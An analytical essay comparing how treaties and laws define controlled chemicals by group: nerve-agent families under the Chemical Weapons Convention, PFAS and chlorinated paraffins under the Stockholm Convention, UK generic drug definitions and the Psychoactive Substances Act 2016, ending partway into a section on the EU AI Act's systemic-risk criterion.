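The defenders' third claim is the hardest to establish. OPCW's guide for diplomats says that grouping chemicals by structure helps to identify those that "might have similar effects". The annex uses the same idea in one of its criteria for Schedule 1, which covers a chemical whose structure is closely related to that of a listed chemical and whose properties are comparable or "can be expected" to be. Governments can therefore list a chemical because of the properties they expect it to have, but WHO's drug committee declined to do so with 4-MEC.

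The expectation is well founded for molecules similar to the known agents, but less so for those that differ more. Sarin and soman differ in one position and are both nerve agents, and the wording of entry 1.A.1 generalises from such cases. Russia argued in 2019 that some members of the two new families, particularly those with the longest carbon chains, might have fairly low toxicity. The objection supported Russia's own narrower proposal, but nobody could refute it from published evidence. When the OPCW's scientific advisers reviewed the open literature in 2018, they found no verifiable toxicity data on any of these agents. The results of later computer studies did not match the toxicity figures that a former Soviet chemist had given for the best-known ones. Nobody has tested more than a minute fraction of 300 billion molecules, and the drafters set the cut-off at a round number, ten carbons,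 although toxicity does not end there.

Families defined by structure can also miss a dangerous chemical completely. The carbamates in entry 1.A.16 interfere with the same enzyme in the nervous system as sarin, VX and the Novichoks, but they have a different core, so a chemist who knew only the older families would have had no structural reason to suspect them. American researchers had studied them as weapons during the Cold War, and they entered the schedules because governments knew of that work. Costanzi and Koblentz add that researchers have reported many other carbamate nerve agents that the new entry does not cover.

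So the claim holds for close relatives of a known agent, is unproven for the outer members of a large family, and fails for agents with an unfamiliar core. These limits have done little damage under the convention, because the harmless members of these families, if there are many, have no peaceful use. They would matter more if listing a chemical sent people to prison. The scientific advisers could find no commercial source or application for any of the families they reviewed. In Australia, the regulator consulted industry and other government bodies before adopting the changes, and expected no economic cost. *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from the foreign ministry (DFAT), reports that nobody was making or using the new chemicals or had ever been interested in doing so.

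Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, which helps to explain why governments accepted structural families in 2019 after many of them had refused them in 1999. The Netherlands opposed Spain's drug proposal partly because it might add hundreds of thousands of untested substances, but twenty years later it co-sponsored two families that are each about a million times larger. An untested relative of a medicine may turn out to be a medicine or be worth studying, whereas a wrong prediction about a Schedule 1 chemical deprives almost nobody of anything useful. The same is not true of entry 2.B.4, because its members include industrial products, and its drafters had to exempt a pesticide.

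## Group listings under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants also lists classes of chemicals, but its chemicals are found in cars, clothes and plastics, so a badly drawn class would burden far more people than a badly drawn class of nerve agents. Governments adopted the convention in 2001 to deal with chemicals that persist in the environment, build up in living tissue, travel far from where people used them and cause harm. A chemical must have all four properties to qualify. Once a government nominates one, the 31 experts on the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee screen it against these criteria, then assess the risk and the options for control. The conference of member governments makes the final decision and can list the chemical in Annex A, for elimination, Annex B, for restriction, or Annex C, for pollutants that industry produces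 unintentionally.

The convention began with twelve pollutants. Most were individual chemicals, such as the pesticides DDT and aldrin, but polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), dioxins and furans were families of chemicals. The conference has since added all 22 pollutants that the committee recommended, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's report *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025). Many of the newer entries are groups, though the conference still names a chemical when the problem is a single molecule. In May 2025 it listed the pesticide chlorpyrifos by name and CAS number, and two groups by definition.

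### Four listings of fluorinated chemicals

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, contain chains of carbon atoms on which fluorine has replaced some or all of the hydrogen. They repel water, oil and dirt. The PFAS that the convention lists are acids, with a fluorinated chain at one end and an acid group at the other. That group contains sulfur in the sulfonic acids, and carbon and oxygen in the carboxylic acids.

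| Acid or group | Carbon atoms | Year and annex | What the entry covers | Exemptions when listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS (sulfonic) | 8 | 2009, Annex B | The acid, its salts and one named precursor | Some uses stayed lawful |
| PFOA (carboxylic) | 8 | 2019, Annex A | The acid, its salts and related compounds | Eight |
| PFHxS (sulfonic) | 6 | 2022, Annex A | The acid, its salts and related compounds | None |
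| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids | 9 to 21 | 2025, Annex A | Thirteen acids, their salts and related compounds | Three |

The 2009 entry is close to a list of named substances. It covers PFOS, its salts and PFOSF, a fluoride from which manufacturers make PFOS and its derivatives. China's member of the review committee argued in 2025 that this listing is so clearly defined that it needs no list of examples. The later entries cover an open class of "related compounds" instead of a single named precursor, and the latest also covers a series of acids instead of a single acid.

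IISD's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) records that the exemptions for PFOA included some firefighting foam. The three exemptions for the long-chain acids are all for replacement parts, such as those for vehicles no longer in mass production. A group entry can therefore treat uses differently, and the conference can give each group the exemptions its users need.

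### What "related compounds" adds

As in the drug conventions, covering salts is a small step. In water a salt releases the same fluorinated part as the acid does.

Listing related compounds extends the controls further. The bond between carbon and fluorine is so strong that the chain survives almost all outdoor conditions, but the other end of the molecule usually breaks more easily. Many different products can lose that end in soil, water or the body and leave the same acid behind. If the treaty banned only the acid, a manufacturer could lawfully sell a coating that later turned into it.

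Decision SC-12/12, reproduced in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), defines the long-chain acids by the formula CnF2n+1COOH, where n runs from 8 to 20. The acid group contains one more carbon, so the acids have 9 to 21 carbons. The decision counts a compound as related if it is "a precursor and may transform to long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids" and contains a fluorinated chain of 8 to 20 carbons attached to something other than fluorine, chlorine or bromine.

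Perfluorononanoic acid is a member because its formula is C8F17COOH, which makes n equal to 8. No one has to assess how it behaves. Perfluorooctyl bromide (PFOB), or C8F17Br, has a chain of the right length but is excluded because the chain is attached to bromine.

Perfluorooctyl iodide (PFOI) differs from perfluorooctyl bromide (PFOB) by one atom, with iodine in place of bromine, but the convention controls only PFOI, through the PFOA listing. The 2025 entry excludes anything that the PFOA listing already covers. Manufacturers turn PFOI into PFOB, which drug companies use to make inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases. The conference therefore exempted this use of PFOI until 2036 at the latest. A pharmaceutical trade body told the review committee that inhaler production takes about 15 tons of PFOB a year and releases less than 6 grams of PFOI.

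Membership here depends on chemical behaviour as well as structure, unlike membership of the families in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemist can read the length of a chain off a diagram, but whether a compound "may transform" into the acid depends on what happens to it over years in the environment. The entry sets no minimum yield or time limit, so it covers compounds that break down into the acid slowly or only in part. A company with an unusual compound has to find evidence of whether it does so or rely on a chemist's prediction. The structural half of the definition limits this work, because a compound without the right chain is outside the class however it breaks down.

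The two halves also make the listings overlap. When a compound with an eight-carbon fluorinated chain breaks down, the acid group can form from the last fluorinated carbon, which gives PFOA, or from the next carbon along, which gives the nine-carbon acid. One compound can yield both, so the 2025 definition has to specify which listing prevails.

### Chlorinated paraffins

Chlorinated paraffins are carbon chains on which chlorine has replaced some of the hydrogen. They make plastics flexible and durable, and they help metalworking fluids withstand heat and pressure. The conference listed the short-chain kind, with 10 to 13 carbons, in 2017, after the committee had reviewed it for ten years. In 2025 the conference added the medium-chain kind through decision SC-12/10, which covers straight chains of 14 to 17 carbons that are at least 45 per cent chlorine by weight.

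No one could list these chemicals one at a time. Manufacturers treat a paraffin feedstock with chlorine, and the chlorine atoms attach at many different places along the chains, so every batch is a mixture. Even a 14-carbon chain with just five chlorines has 1,001 possible arrangements if each carbon holds no more than one chlorine. The same assumption gives these totals for the whole class, leaving aside differences in three-dimensional shape:

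| Carbon atoms in the chain | Fewest chlorines covered | Chlorine by weight at that number | Chlorine by weight with one fewer | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 47.8% | 42.2% | 7,506 |
| 15 | 5 | 46.1% | 40.5% | 15,523 |
| 16 | 6 | 49.1% | 44.5% | 29,435 |
| 17 | 6 | 47.6% | 43.0% | 61,054 |

That makes 113,518 molecules, most of which nobody has isolated or named. The commercial mixtures do have registry numbers. An aerospace trade body told the review committee that it had identified 82 of these numbers, and that some long-chain paraffins could also contain medium-chain ones. A list of the 82 numbers would miss any such long-chain paraffins.

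The second column comes from the treaty, which defines the class in two ways. A product is included if it contains chains of the specified length at 45 per cent chlorine or more, or if it contains molecules with at least the number of chlorines in the table. The weights show that the second definition applies the 45 per cent threshold to individual molecules. C14H25Cl5 is included, at 47.8 per cent chlorine. C16H29Cl5 also has five chlorines, but its longer chain reduces the proportion to 44.5 per cent, so on its own it is excluded. The second definition matters for mixtures, because a product that averages 42 per cent chlorine may still contain many molecules above 45 per cent.

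Read strictly, that would cover a product containing a single qualifying molecule, so there is a concentration limit. Annex A normally does not apply to traces of a listed chemical that get into a product unintentionally. For medium-chain paraffins, this exclusion ends once the molecules in the table together make up more than 3 per cent of the product's weight. For example, a long-chain paraffin containing 2 per cent of these molecules as an unintended impurity can stay on the market, but one containing 5 per cent needs an exemption.

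The 3 per cent limit is a concession to industry and has no basis in toxicology. Committee members recalled in 2025 that the conference had chosen it to make ratification easier, and Japan's member said it reflected what production processes could achieve. Several members saw no point in studying the molecules below the limit again, since the committee had already found them to be persistent pollutants. Alaska Community Action on Toxics, a campaign group, wanted a limit of 0.1 per cent. The conference will review the limit at its fourteenth meeting and at every second meeting after that, aiming to lower it.

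The decision also encourages governments to make manufacturers disclose how much of these molecules their products contain. Manufacturers may instead report the share of chains with 14 to 17 carbons in the feedstock, which is far easier than measuring the finished mixture.

### Moving to the next relative

The parties to the convention listed PFOS, which has eight carbons, before PFHxS, which has six, and short-chain chlorinated paraffins before medium-chain ones. An obvious explanation is that manufacturers switched to the closest chemical still allowed, and the parties then listed that one too.

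The dates alone cannot establish this, because a committee working steadily through a chemical family would produce much the same sequence, and a company may have sold the second product all along. The long-chain acids also don't fit the pattern, since they have longer chains than PFOA, while the substitutes that worried governments in 2025 have shorter ones. UNEP's *Listing of long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, their salts and related compounds* (2025) includes a draft decision that urges governments to check whether potential alternatives are themselves persistent pollutants, and it gives "some short-chain" PFAS as an example. This shows that negotiators expected a move to the nearest unlisted relatives, but not how large the move has been.

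The European Union has already acted against one such relative, PFHxA, a carboxylic acid with six carbons, two fewer than PFOA. The convention does not list it. According to National Law Review's *New EU PFHxA Limits Take Effect Amid Expanding PFAS Rules*, EU limits on PFHxA in clothing and footwear apply from 10 October 2026. They also cover related substances, which the EU defines as those likely, judging by their molecular structure, to break down into PFHxA. This definition should be easier to apply than the treaty's "may transform" because a company can predict the breakdown from the structure.

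Flame retardants give more direct evidence of substitution. The conference listed decaBDE in 2017. Norway has since nominated DBDPE, a similar molecule in which a short carbon link replaces the oxygen between two rings. National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* reports Norway's claim that production and use of DBDPE have grown over the past decade, largely because it replaces decaBDE. Norway is arguing for a listing, so its explanation deserves some caution, but the volume is substantial. The EU alone imports between 10,000 and 100,000 tons of DBDPE a year. The committee's first screening of DBDPE was due in September 2026, nine years after decaBDE was listed.

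If fluorinated chemicals and paraffins have followed the same course, a group entry would have blocked some of the substitutions. A company that gives up one long-chain acid can't switch to any of the twelve others, but it can still look for a substitute outside the series.

### The indicative lists

Customs officers and parts manufacturers can do little with a formula, so the conference asked for an indicative list for each of PFOA, PFHxS and the long-chain acids. An indicative list is published and names known members of a class without limiting the class to them. The review committee maintains the three lists. IISD explains that they can also include substances that are possible in theory but that chemists can't yet make, so that companies know to avoid them at the design stage.

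The PFOA and PFHxS lists also show substances that fall outside the definitions, according to CDX Regulatory News' *POPRC-20 Reviews Indicative Lists for PFOA and PFHxS Compounds* (2025). This helps companies check whether they may keep using a substance, but at the committee's 2025 meeting an observer from China objected that mixing covered and excluded substances would confuse the people applying the lists. China's member, Xuezhi Xiao, asked whether the lists were part of the convention. He pointed out that some substances appeared on both the PFOA and the long-chain list, and feared that this could put countries in breach. The chair, Peter Dawson, replied that the obligation comes from the definition and that a list only helps governments apply it.

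Dawson's answer settles which text prevails, but a company still cannot assume that a product is permitted because the list omits it, and a regulator cannot rely on an entry alone to prove that a substance is covered. The experts disagreed about whether some substances belonged in the group. Sweden's observer said that certain fluorinated aldehydes and ketones did not belong with the long-chain acids.

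In October 2025 the committee took note of the three lists, invited comments by 31 March 2026 and set up a working group to revise the lists. At Xiao's request it dropped a reference to a fourth list, for PFOS. The UK government then published *Call for comments on a revised indicative list for long-chain PFCAs* (2026). The lists were on the agenda again for the committee's meeting of 21–25 September 2026, according to IISD's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026).

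Some governments prefer to name individual substances in their own laws. Taiwan's environment ministry says it has followed the convention since 2010 and has so far listed 508 PFAS individually, according to 聯合新聞網's *提前蒐集與傳遞 環境部持續溝通強化PFAS資訊*. The ministry has to keep adding names as more substances are identified as belonging to the treaty's classes.

### Why list group by group?

One argument against listing chemicals one at a time is that it is slow. The committee has recommended 22 pollutants for listing in about twenty annual meetings. At that rate, separate reviews of the thirteen long-chain acids would take more than a decade, not counting their precursors. A group review can also use read-across, in which experts infer the properties of an untested chemical from those of similar chemicals that have been tested.

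The committee can use read-across only if its members accept it. In 2025 it considered brominated and mixed brominated-chlorinated dioxins and furans, which are by-products of processes such as waste burning. One of the experts who drafted the risk profile said the group could include up to 4,200 chemicals, most of them without data. Most of the committee wanted to move ahead, partly because these chemicals resemble the chlorinated dioxins that the convention already lists. Xiao doubted that the evidence supported conclusions about the whole group, and he questioned the use of read-across. He and India's member, Amit Raj, also wanted firmer proof of a link between long-range transport and harm to people. The committee works by consensus where it can, so it postponed the decision for a year.

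Several members said everyone had agreed that some of these chemicals met all the criteria. An observer from the United States suggested narrowing the group to molecules with at least four bromine or chlorine atoms, for which the evidence was better. A group defined too broadly can thus hold back chemicals about which there is little doubt. Naming each chemical avoids this problem.

Companies raise a different objection, that they often don't know whether they use a member of a group. A car can have 9,000 components, and suppliers may not reveal what is in them until the law requires it. At the 2025 conference, governments requested exemptions that the committee had never examined, and the listing of the medium-chain paraffins ended up with many exemptions, some lasting until 2041. The campaign network IPEN complained that governments had added exemptions "just in case". Group entries probably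 make this problem worse, but they don't cause all of it. At the same conference, governments reopened the listing of UV-328, a single chemical, because the aircraft industry needed it for sealants and tape.

Listing all PFAS in one entry would end the search for the next related chemical within that family. But the convention requires evidence of four properties, and evidence about PFOA does little to show whether every other fluorinated chemical builds up in living tissue or travels long distances. One entry would also cover PFOB and PTFE (Teflon), and the conference would have to negotiate the exemptions for all PFAS together. The EU is attempting to restrict all PFAS, although it is disputed whether restricting the less harmful ones is fair. National Law Review's *Latest Updates on Per- and Polyfluorinated Substances (PFAS)* reports that the EU's chemicals agency was still finishing its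 assessment in September 2026.

Listing chemicals group by group lets the conference act as far as the evidence supports, and it is the only workable approach for mixtures such as the paraffins. Its weakness is the delay between groups. The committee first found in January 2022 that the long-chain acids met its screening criteria, and their listing takes effect on 16 December 2026 for countries that have not opted out. A manufacturer that switches to an unlisted related chemical today could expect to sell it for about five years, and longer if no government has yet nominated it.

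## The case for defining by effect: from UK generic drug definitions to a blanket ban

New drug controls in Britain have always come less than five years apart, but drug sellers can also change their products much faster than a chemical company can. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. Ministers add to the lists on advice from the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), a body of independent experts. According to the ACMD's *Definitions for Psychoactive Substances Bill* (2015), it usually took 6 to 12 months to control a new drug after it was identified in the UK, because the council had to gather evidence of harm and both Houses of Parliament had to examine the change. More than 100 new substances were reaching Europe each year.

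The government tried to get ahead of the sellers by widening its definitions. It moved from naming individual drugs to defining structural families, and in 2016 it banned the supply of almost anything that affects the mind.

### From ecstasy to mephedrone

The 1971 Act began mostly as a list of names. In 1977 the government added structural definitions of two families, the phenethylamines and the tryptamines, which include ecstasy and many hallucinogens. The law therefore covered ecstasy about a decade before the drug became popular in Britain in the late 1980s.

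A later generic definition did not last as well. In April 2010 the government put mephedrone, a stimulant related to the cathinone found naturally in khat, in Class B together with other chemicals with the same core structure. Sellers soon offered naphyrone, which fell outside the definition because it has a double ring in place of the required single ring, and in July the government had to add a second definition.

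### One definition taken apart

Synthetic cannabinoids act on the same brain receptors as THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis. Sellers usually spray them on plant material, and many of the products are known as Spice. The ACMD recommended a structural definition for them in 2009 because their molecules can be slightly altered in so many places, according to its later report *Cumyl-PeGaClone and other recently encountered synthetic cannabinoid receptor agonists*.

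Most of these molecules have a core of fused rings, a tail attached to the core, and a short link that joins the core to a fourth part, the linked group. The drugs' names often abbreviate these parts. In MDMB-CHMICA, for example, MDMB is the linked group, CHM the tail, I the core (indole) and CA the link.

| Drug | Tail | Core | Link | Linked group | Covered by the structural definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
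| JWH-018 | Five-carbon chain | Indole | Carbonyl | Naphthalene rings | Yes, since 2009 |
| MDMB-CHMICA | Carbon ring on a short stem | Indole | Carboxamide | Amino acid derivative | Only since December 2016 |
| MDMB-CHMCZCA | Carbon ring on a short stem | Carbazole | Carboxamide | Amino acid derivative | Not by the 2016 text |
| MDMB-5Br-INACA | None | Indazole, with a bromine atom | Carboxamide | Amino acid derivative | Not by the 2016 text |

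The 2009 definition described several combinations of parts. One was an indole core joined through a carbonyl link to naphthalene, with a choice of tails and any additions to the rings. That combination covered JWH-018, an ingredient of early Spice, and many related compounds that nobody had sold. MDMB-CHMICA also has an indole core, but its link and linked group are different, so the definition did not cover it. The ACMD's *Further consideration of the synthetic cannabinoids* (2012) led to a second, longer set of combinations in 2013, which did not cover MDMB-CHMICA either.

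ACMD (2014) then proposed a different kind of definition for this "third generation". It takes JWH-018 as a template and lists replacements for each of the molecule's four parts. Like the families in the Chemical Weapons Convention, it covers every combination of the listed parts, including MDMB-CHMICA.

Sellers could still use a part that was not on the lists. MDMB-CHMCZCA is MDMB-CHMICA with the indole core replaced by carbazole, which has one more ring. A forensic company found it in 13 British samples in 2016, before the new definition took effect that December, but nobody has reported it in the UK since. MDMB-5Br-INACA falls outside the definition because it lacks the required tail. By 2022 laboratories were finding tailless compounds in British smoking mixtures. They may be weaker, but sellers also market them as ingredients, sometimes with instructions for the single chemical step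 that turns them into a potent drug.

The ACMD considered naming the new drugs individually, which would have been quicker, but it expected further variants to make the list outdated, so it recommended widening the definition again. It also reported that the existing definition, six years after its adoption, still covered the great majority of synthetic cannabinoids found in Britain, though the standard laboratory tests may miss some of the newest compounds. The drugs that fell outside it therefore do not show that the definition had failed.

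Keeping medicines and research chemicals out of each wider definition took work. In an addendum to its 2014 report, the ACMD admitted that its draft would have controlled zafirlukast, the active ingredient of a licensed medicine. ACMD (2016) lists the later corrections, which included two more cores, four other structures and ten exempted compounds. Two years passed between the first proposal and the law. Even then, the definition inadvertently controlled many compounds with no psychoactive effect, according to the ACMD's *Considerations of barriers to research part 1*. The government narrowed it in 2019.

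### Banning the effect

In 2013 a Home Office minister, Norman Baker, asked a panel of experts how to deal with new drugs more quickly. The panel recommended a general ban on distributing them. Parliament passed a wider version as the Psychoactive Substances Act, which took effect on 26 May 2016.

The *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* defines a psychoactive substance as any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it, unless it is exempt. A substance produces such an effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so affects "the person's mental functioning or emotional state". The definition does not mention structure, novelty or harm, so a synthetic cannabinoid with a new core is illegal to sell from the day it first appears, provided that it can produce a psychoactive effect.

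Coffee and beer also meet the definition, so the Act exempts caffeine and alcohol, as well as nicotine, tobacco, food, medicinal products, and activities such as health care and research. It also exempts every drug controlled under the 1971 Act, so that no drug falls under both laws.

A purpose criterion further limits the Act's offences to substances that people distribute for human consumption for their psychoactive effects. Barrister Blogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) repeats the complaint that the definition probably includes air freshener, flowers and incense, but accepts that nobody would prosecute a florist. Florists do not sell flowers for customers to consume for a high, so the absurdity lies mostly in the definition, not in the offences.

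Making, supplying, importing or exporting a psychoactive substance, or possessing one with intent to supply it, is an offence punishable by up to seven years in prison. Possession for personal use is lawful except in prisons and other custodial institutions, where the maximum sentence is two years. The 1971 Act is much harsher. Supplying a Class A drug can bring a life sentence, and possessing a drug in any of the three classes is normally a crime.

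The British Act was modelled on Ireland's Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010, which also punishes sale, import and export but not simple possession, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Irish definition is narrower because it covers only substances that cause hallucinations, dependence, or a "significant" change in functions such as thinking, mood or movement. The British Act has no such threshold, so prosecutors have less to prove, but it also covers substances with much milder effects. Barrister Blogger saw no reason to expect the British Act to be easier to enforce than the Irish one.

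### The scientists' objections

The ACMD supported a blanket ban on new drugs and welcomed the absence of a general possession offence. But its letter to the Home Secretary, Theresa May, *Psychoactive Substances Bill* (2015), warned that the bill went much further than the panel had advised. The panel wanted to ban new substances except those that posed little or no harm, whereas the bill also covered old ones and had no harm test. The council thought courts could convict people for selling benign or even helpful products, such as herbal remedies. A young adult who ordered small amounts online for friends could face prosecution for supply. The council also predicted that closing the shops would push sales to illegal dealers and the internet.

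In August 2015 the council offered alternative wording. One version covered only compounds people had made by chemical reaction. The version it preferred covered substances that might threaten public health as much as drugs already under international control.

In the Home Office's *Psychoactive Substances Bill* (2015), May rejected limiting the ban to synthetic drugs because this would encourage sellers to switch to natural ones, some of which are harmful. She also rejected a proposal to cover only substances "pharmacologically similar" to controlled drugs. American law had a similar test for analogues, and forensic scientists, lawyers and courts disagreed about what it meant. Her officials also thought that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, would escape the ban because it was not similar to any controlled drug.

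Her answer on harm was stronger. Most new drugs have no data on their short-term or long-term effects, so a harm test would have brought back the old system's main weakness, the delays caused by missing evidence. The drawback of leaving it out is that a seller cannot defend a new substance by showing that it is safe. The government has to exempt it first.

After accepting that the bill would cover old and natural substances, ACMD (2015) made a final proposal in October to use laboratory tests to determine what was psychoactive. A substance would qualify if it acted on the same target in the body as a known controlled drug, which would have brought the effect-based definition close to a functional one. The council also suggested an indicative list of classes, including stimulants, hallucinogens and substances that act through the opioid system.

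May refused to put either in the Act. She wanted the law to be neutral about technology, and argued that the 1971 Act does not specify how to prove that a drug is controlled. The comparison is not very convincing, because under the 1971 Act a chemist has to establish only what a substance is, which existing methods usually settle, while under the new Act someone also has to show what it does to a person. The council's chair, Les Iversen, told MPs that this was the critical point, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

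Official guidance reintroduced the laboratory tests. To prosecute, police first have a forensic provider match the sample to a reference substance. Government scientists then supply results from tests on cells or receptors and an expert's statement. If nobody has tested the compound before, the police must commission the tests and then decide whether to continue the case. Courts have since accepted nitrous oxide and several synthetic cannabinoids as psychoactive.

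The ACMD also persuaded the government to exempt scientific research and all herbal and homeopathic products, to agree to consult the council before using certain powers under the Act, and to promise a review after 30 months.

### What happened after May 2016

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared conditions before and after the Act. It followed a chain of expected results, from shop closures to lower availability, less use and finally less harm. The ban applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. Third-generation synthetic cannabinoids also moved to Class B in December 2016, seven months after the Act took effect, which further complicated the comparison. In the figures below, "new drugs" means what the review calls new psychoactive substances.

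| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who used new drugs in the past year | 244,000 (2015/16) | 143,000 (2016/17); 121,000 (2017/18) |
| The same, aged 16 to 24 | 162,000 (2015/16) | 75,000 (2016/17); 70,000 (2017/18) |
| Telephone enquiries about new drugs to the national poisons service | 464 (year to May 2016) | 143 (year to May 2017) |
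| Scottish prisoners who said they had used new drugs in prison | 11% (2015) | 18% (2017) |
| New drugs that government laboratories identified for the first time in the UK | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) |

The open trade collapsed. Within six months police forces reported that 31 "head shops", which sold drugs and drug equipment, had shut and another 332 retailers had stopped selling new drugs. The Act was only partly responsible. Shops in Northern Ireland had already stopped selling these drugs after police and Belfast City Council used consumer protection rules against them, and an operation in Scotland in October 2015 had almost ended the retail trade there.

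The evidence from websites is more persuasive. The National Crime Agency knew of 104 sites selling new drugs from the UK before the Act. By the time the Act took effect, 68 had closed or withdrawn the drugs, and 17 said they had moved to other EU countries. Only three of the original sites were still active in August 2017. Many sites had held closing-down sales just before the deadline, which suggests the owners were responding to the ban.

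Use fell too, by about two-fifths in a year among people aged 16 to 59. Almost all the fall was among people who also took other illegal drugs. Among everyone else, the proportion who used new drugs stayed at 0.1 per cent, so the change in legal status does not seem to have deterred many people by itself. Higher prices and fewer places to buy are a likelier explanation. One Scottish charity reported that the price of synthetic cannabinoids had risen from £7 to £12 a gram over three years.

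The household survey behind these figures largely misses prisoners and homeless people, who had some of the worst problems. In English prisons and other secure settings, the number of adults in treatment for new drugs rose by a third in the Act's first year. Homeless people and drug workers reported large falls in some areas and none in others. Dealers in several cities added Spice to the heroin and crack they already sold, much as the ACMD had predicted. Nitrous oxide use hardly changed, at 2.3 per cent of adults under 60 in 2013/14 and 2.4 per cent in 2016/17.

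The evidence on harm is also mixed. Calls to the poisons service were already falling before the Act, from 669 in the year to May 2015. Hospital studies in Edinburgh and London found no significant reduction in cases, and in the London hospital, cases involving synthetic cannabinoids rose from 7 to 15 a month. Deaths linked to new drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. The same ban applied in all three countries, so it cannot explain both trends.

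Prosecutors used the Act sparingly. They brought 272 cases in England, Wales and Scotland up to the end of 2017 (March 2018 for Scotland), which produced 183 convictions. In 2017 there were 215 prosecutions in England and Wales, against about 42,000 under the 1971 Act, partly because the newer Act has no general possession offence. Police and prosecutors dropped 42 per cent of recorded offences in England and Wales because of problems with evidence or because prosecution was not in the public interest. The Home Office did not separate the two reasons, so the figure does not show how much the need to prove an effect limited prosecutions.

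The Act also failed to stop new drugs from appearing, although one of its main aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game between chemists and the law. Eight new drugs a year are too few to show a trend. A Welsh testing service found 73 new drugs in its samples in the year after the Act, down from 128 in the year before it, but those that remained tended to be more potent. The Home Office suggests that chemists still had a reason to avoid the 1971 Act's heavier penalties, and that many were designing drugs for other countries.

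The Home Office concluded in its review that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, read the same review as an admission of failure in its *Psychoactive substances act* (2018). The Home Office has the better case on shops and use among the general population, but Transform is right about dealers and the continuing supply of new substances. The ACMD has since examined how the two Acts work together, but gave its report to the Home Office in confidence, according to a ministerial answer copied by Parallel Parliament. In the same answer, the government said it had no plans to change either system substantially.

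### Why the lists kept growing

By the time of the review, the 1971 Act controlled more than 500 new drugs, according to the Home Office (2018). The government continued to list drugs after the blanket ban, adding 29 in June 2017 alone. The ACMD issued 17 reports between 2023 and 2025, including some on synthetic cathinones and opioids, according to its annual report for those years.

The main reason is that the 2016 Act treats every substance it covers alike. Its seven-year maximum applies to both a mild stimulant and an opioid that can kill in tiny amounts, because nobody has to assess harm before the ban applies. Listing a substance under the 1971 Act lets penalties differ by harm again. In 2017, people imprisoned under the 2016 Act for possessing a substance with intent to supply it received ten months on average. Average prison terms for producing or supplying listed drugs, or possessing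 them with intent to supply, ranged from 15 months for Class C to 45 months for Class A.

Listing a drug also makes possessing it an offence, which is why the government placed nitrous oxide in Class C in November 2023, against the ACMD's advice. Supplying it for its effects had been illegal since 2016, but people could legally carry and use it. Because cooks, hospitals and factories need the gas, the new rules name it but penalise possession only when the holder intends to inhale it without a medical or dental reason.

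Treaty obligations also required the UK to control the synthetic cannabinoid Cumyl-PeGaClone when the UN scheduled it, although no British laboratory had reported finding it. The ACMD mentioned the 2016 Act as a fallback for similar compounds but thought they should be subject to the same controls as other synthetic cannabinoids.

The two systems have sometimes conflicted. In December 2016 the ACMD wanted temporary listings for U-47,700, an opioid, and for a group of sedatives. A temporary listing would have removed these drugs from the 2016 Act, so possessing them in prison would no longer have been an offence. The minister therefore refused and waited for a permanent listing, which came the following June.

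Nitazenes show how the lists and the blanket ban work together. They are synthetic opioids, often much stronger than heroin. Two of them, clonitazene and etonitazene, were already in Class A by name, and the 2016 Act banned the supply of any others. But someone who sold an unlisted nitazene faced at most seven years in prison, while a heroin dealer could get life. The ACMD therefore recommended a definition based on the chemical skeleton the drugs share, and revised its draft to include relatives of a new variant, ethyleneoxynitazene. The definition took effect in January 2025, and any nitazene that meets it is now in Class A without having to be named.

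The cannabinoid definitions also need further work. The ACMD's *Semi-synthetic cannabinoids related to tetrahydro-cannabinol and cannabidiol* identified harmful compounds outside the existing definitions and recommended wider wording. While ministers consider such recommendations, the 2016 Act already bans selling the compounds for their psychoactive effects.

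## The case for a general criterion with a named list: the EU AI Act

Britain took 45 years to combine a list of named drugs with a blanket ban, and the two laws still interfere with each other. The EU put a general criterion and a list of names in the same chapter of its AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024.

The argument for this hybrid designation is that a criterion covers a new AI model immediately, even if no official has heard of it, while a list lets a customer or a journalist look a model up without measuring anything. If officials can also decide on individual models, they can add a dangerous one that the criterion misses and exempt a harmless one that it covers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can bring a model into the class by naming it, whereas the Stockholm Convention's indicative lists are only for information.

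The class is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which broadly means models whose abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. A company may still sell such a model, but according to the European Commission it must test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An open-source model in the class also loses its exemption from some paperwork. A classification mistake therefore costs a company money or leaves a risky model with less supervision, but it does not lead to a prison sentence.

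### The criterion and the two numbers

A model in this class must first be general-purpose. The Act requires it to show "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but gives companies no way to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore set a threshold as a guide. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That amount of compute is typical for training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large dataset. A model above the threshold may still not count if it lacks generality, and a sufficiently general model below it may count.

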